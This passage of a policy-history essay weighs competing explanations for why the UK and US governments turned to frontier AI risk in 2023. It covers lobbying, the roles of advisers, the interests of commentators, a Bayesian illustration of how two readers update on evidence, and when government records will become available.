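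Guo and Zhang argue that security language helps explain how AI reached the top of the political agenda, but not what each government then did about it. They attribute those responses to established habits of government. The EU treated AI as a product to certify, the United States as a set of risks to manage in fields such as finance and employment, and China as a source of content to control. Their results fit the view that one cause explains the timing of the 2023 turn and others explain its form. But they did not include Britain, and because their texts start in 2023, they cannot compare official language before and after the change.

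Ulnicane, who also worked from documents, found that the first international initiatives on generative AI, including the British summit, treated governance mostly as risk management. Governments gave the public only a small role, although people were already using the technology widely. Ulnicane calls this narrow, technical approach a "governance fix". The finding describes the policy well, but company lobbying, safety advisers and cautious civil servants could each have produced that policy.

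Journalists have looked more at people and money. Byline Times (2023) published The Citizens' investigation of the British taskforce. The investigation suggested that the taskforce's members might "sideline public safety and prosperity", which is a prediction about their decisions based on their backgrounds. Research into people's backgrounds can reveal conflicts of interest that official documents leave out, but it is likely to find some kinds of influence more easily than others. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so a reporter can trace them quickly, but a conversation between a minister and a chief executive may leave no public record.

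Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. But none of the experts they interviewed worked for a developer at the time, so they heard more from outside observers than from insiders.

### Interests in the answer

The British government's denial that effective altruists drove its policy is weak evidence, because the government would probably have denied it whether or not it was true. A government looks weak when it admits that someone steered it.

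Advocates have reason to describe their influence differently to different audiences. In a review of its own work, Open Philanthropy claimed some credit for the summit and the executive order. RAND's president sounded prouder of RAND's part in the order at an internal meeting than RAND did when answering critics.

Companies like to appear responsible. Experts told Wei and colleagues that one motive was "to look good". Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praising the British institute as one that "moves as quickly as a tech startup". The praise may well be deserved, but Anthropic also benefits if people believe that voluntary testing works.

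Some historians of the policy also took part in it. Ritchie and colleagues write that the idea of frontier AI "proved useful enough to gain currency". Anderljung, one of the three authors, led the paper they cite for the idea. Ritchie and colleagues may be right that it spread because it was useful, but a critic would also have asked who promoted it.

The critics have interests too. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, objects to the "outsized resources" that go to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. AlgorithmWatch works on present harms, so it competes with AI safety groups for attention and probably for some of the same money.

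Well-informed people with no ties to any side are hard to find. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. Wei and colleagues' own study of capture needed approval from RAND's ethics committee. That is no reason to distrust the study, but it shows how small the field is.

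### Mixing the cause with the verdict

Many writers use the same argument to explain why governments acted and to judge whether they should have. Landau-Taylor, for example, argues that AI safety advocates have gained real power and that their strategy will backfire. He expects that if they convince the American government that AI is the key to humanity's future, the government will speed up AI development for military purposes. His warning depends on the advocates being influential. He writes that he raised a similar objection with leading figures in the movement in 2013, so evidence of their influence would also help vindicate him.

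Loi and colleagues draw a different conclusion from some of the same facts. They argue that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current profits, and that it diverts attention from people's rights. They cite Max Katz, whom Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed in 2022 with Martin Heinrich, later one of Schumer's leading senators on AI, and they say this demonstrates a direct channel of influence. But as with the other fellows, the placement doesn't show that Katz changed the senator's mind.

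People's opinions about the danger probably also affect where they look for causes. Those who think advanced AI could be catastrophic may see nothing odd in Sunak's behaviour, because in their view he heard a serious warning and acted on it. Those who think the fear is baseless have to explain why a prime minister believed it, and money and lobbying are obvious places to look. Either group could be right about the danger and still wrong about the causes, because lobbyists sometimes persuade governments to do sensible things, and leaders can make honest mistakes without being lobbied.

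*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, challenges recent versions of the argument that AI agents would seek power at humanity's expense. It mentions Sunak's summit as a sign of international concern that ought to rest on a strong argument. If the paper is right, one of the main reasons for worrying about extinction is weaker than many people thought. That would bear on whether the summit was justified, but would not show who persuaded Sunak to hold it.

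The charge of regulatory capture is especially hard to assess without judging the policy itself, because capture is defined partly in terms of the public interest. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve. Two people could therefore agree on what happened at every meeting between Sunak and the companies and still disagree about capture, if one thinks that testing models for weapons risks protects the public and the other thinks it distracts officials from discrimination.

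### Two readers and a memo

Fair-minded people who see the same evidence can still disagree widely if they started with very different views. For example, two readers might be considering whether advisers from the AI safety community caused the British government to turn to frontier AI risk. The numbers in this example are invented, and it treats the question as a simple yes or no, although advisers may have been one cause among several.

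The sceptical reader starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the claim is true, which is a probability of 25%. The convinced reader starts with odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

Both then learn that people from the AI safety community worked on the taskforce. They agree that the chance of this was 80% if advisers caused the turn and 50% if something else did, since the government would have needed people who could test models in either case. The evidence is therefore 1.6 times as likely if advisers caused the turn (0.8 divided by 0.5), so each reader multiplies her odds by 1.6. The sceptic's odds become 1.6 to 3, which is a probability of about 35% (1.6 divided by 4.6). The other reader reaches about 83%. Both are now more confident that advisers caused the turn, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 50 percentage points to 48.

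Now suppose a historian finds a memo, dated before the turn, in which an adviser persuades a reluctant prime minister to concentrate on extreme risks. The readers put the chance of finding such a memo at only 30% even if advisers were responsible, since people often persuade each other in conversation. They put it at 2% if advisers were not responsible. The memo is 15 times as likely if advisers were responsible, so the readers multiply their odds for that claim by 15.

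| | Sceptical reader | Convinced reader |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 3 (25%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| After learning about the taskforce | 1.6 to 3 (35%) | 4.8 to 1 (83%) |
| If a memo then appears | 8 to 1 (89%) | 72 to 1 (99%) |
| If a full search finds no memo | 0.38 to 1 (28%) | 3.4 to 1 (77%) |

The readers' views end up close together after they see the memo because it would be so surprising to find one if advisers had not been responsible. Failing to find one would change their views much less. They put the chance of finding nothing at 70% even if the claim was true, and at 98% if it was false, so they would multiply their odds on the claim by only about 0.71.

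Much of the disagreement among real readers over the taskforce's staff is about how likely Hogarth was to hire safety advisers even if they had not caused the turn. A critic who thinks the government had plenty of other experts to choose from might put that chance at 20% instead of 50%. This evidence alone would then raise the sceptical reader's estimate that the advisers did cause the turn from 25% to 57%. Someone who thinks that almost everybody able to test these models belonged to the safety community might put the chance at 80% whether or not the advisers caused the turn, and would learn nothing from their presence.

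### The unopened records

A memo of this kind could be in Downing Street's files. British departments generally transfer the records they select for preservation to the National Archives within 20 years, so papers from spring 2023 should become available in about 2043, apart from any that officials keep closed. People can request them earlier under freedom of information law, but officials can refuse to release papers about how ministers formed a policy if they judge that the public interest favours secrecy. Ministers' private messages are less certain to survive. A WhatsApp exchange between Sunak and an adviser, for example, may be lost if nobody copied it into the official record.

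Biden's White House papers should be available sooner. According to the Biden Presidential Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people can request them under the Freedom of Information Act from 20 January 2030, although the library may open some before then. The papers could include any RAND drafts of the order and the White House's own earlier versions.

The most useful papers may take longer. Before releasing presidential records, archivists check them for six kinds of restricted material, including confidential advice, according to a US National Archives notice (2026). A memo in which an aide urged Biden to act on catastrophic risk would probably count as confidential advice, which the law allows a president to restrict for up to 12 years after leaving office, or until January 2037 in Biden's case. Requests can also take years to process, and CBS News reported that someone asking for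 records at the George W. Bush library might wait 12 years. With a similar delay, a historian who applied to Biden's library on the first possible day would get an answer in 2042, about a year before the British files are due.

Even the 2030 date depends on the Presidential Records Act, which the Trump administration argues is unconstitutional and is trying to overturn. In April 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight joined historians in suing over a Justice Department move that the group said would block access to hundreds of millions of documents from current and past administrations (American Oversight 2026). A court blocked the move, and the government appealed. American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) reports that these groups filed briefs defending the law in August. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records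 Ownership Claim* reports that the appeals judges later questioned the administration's lawyer closely about what limits, if any, apply to a president's authority over his own papers.
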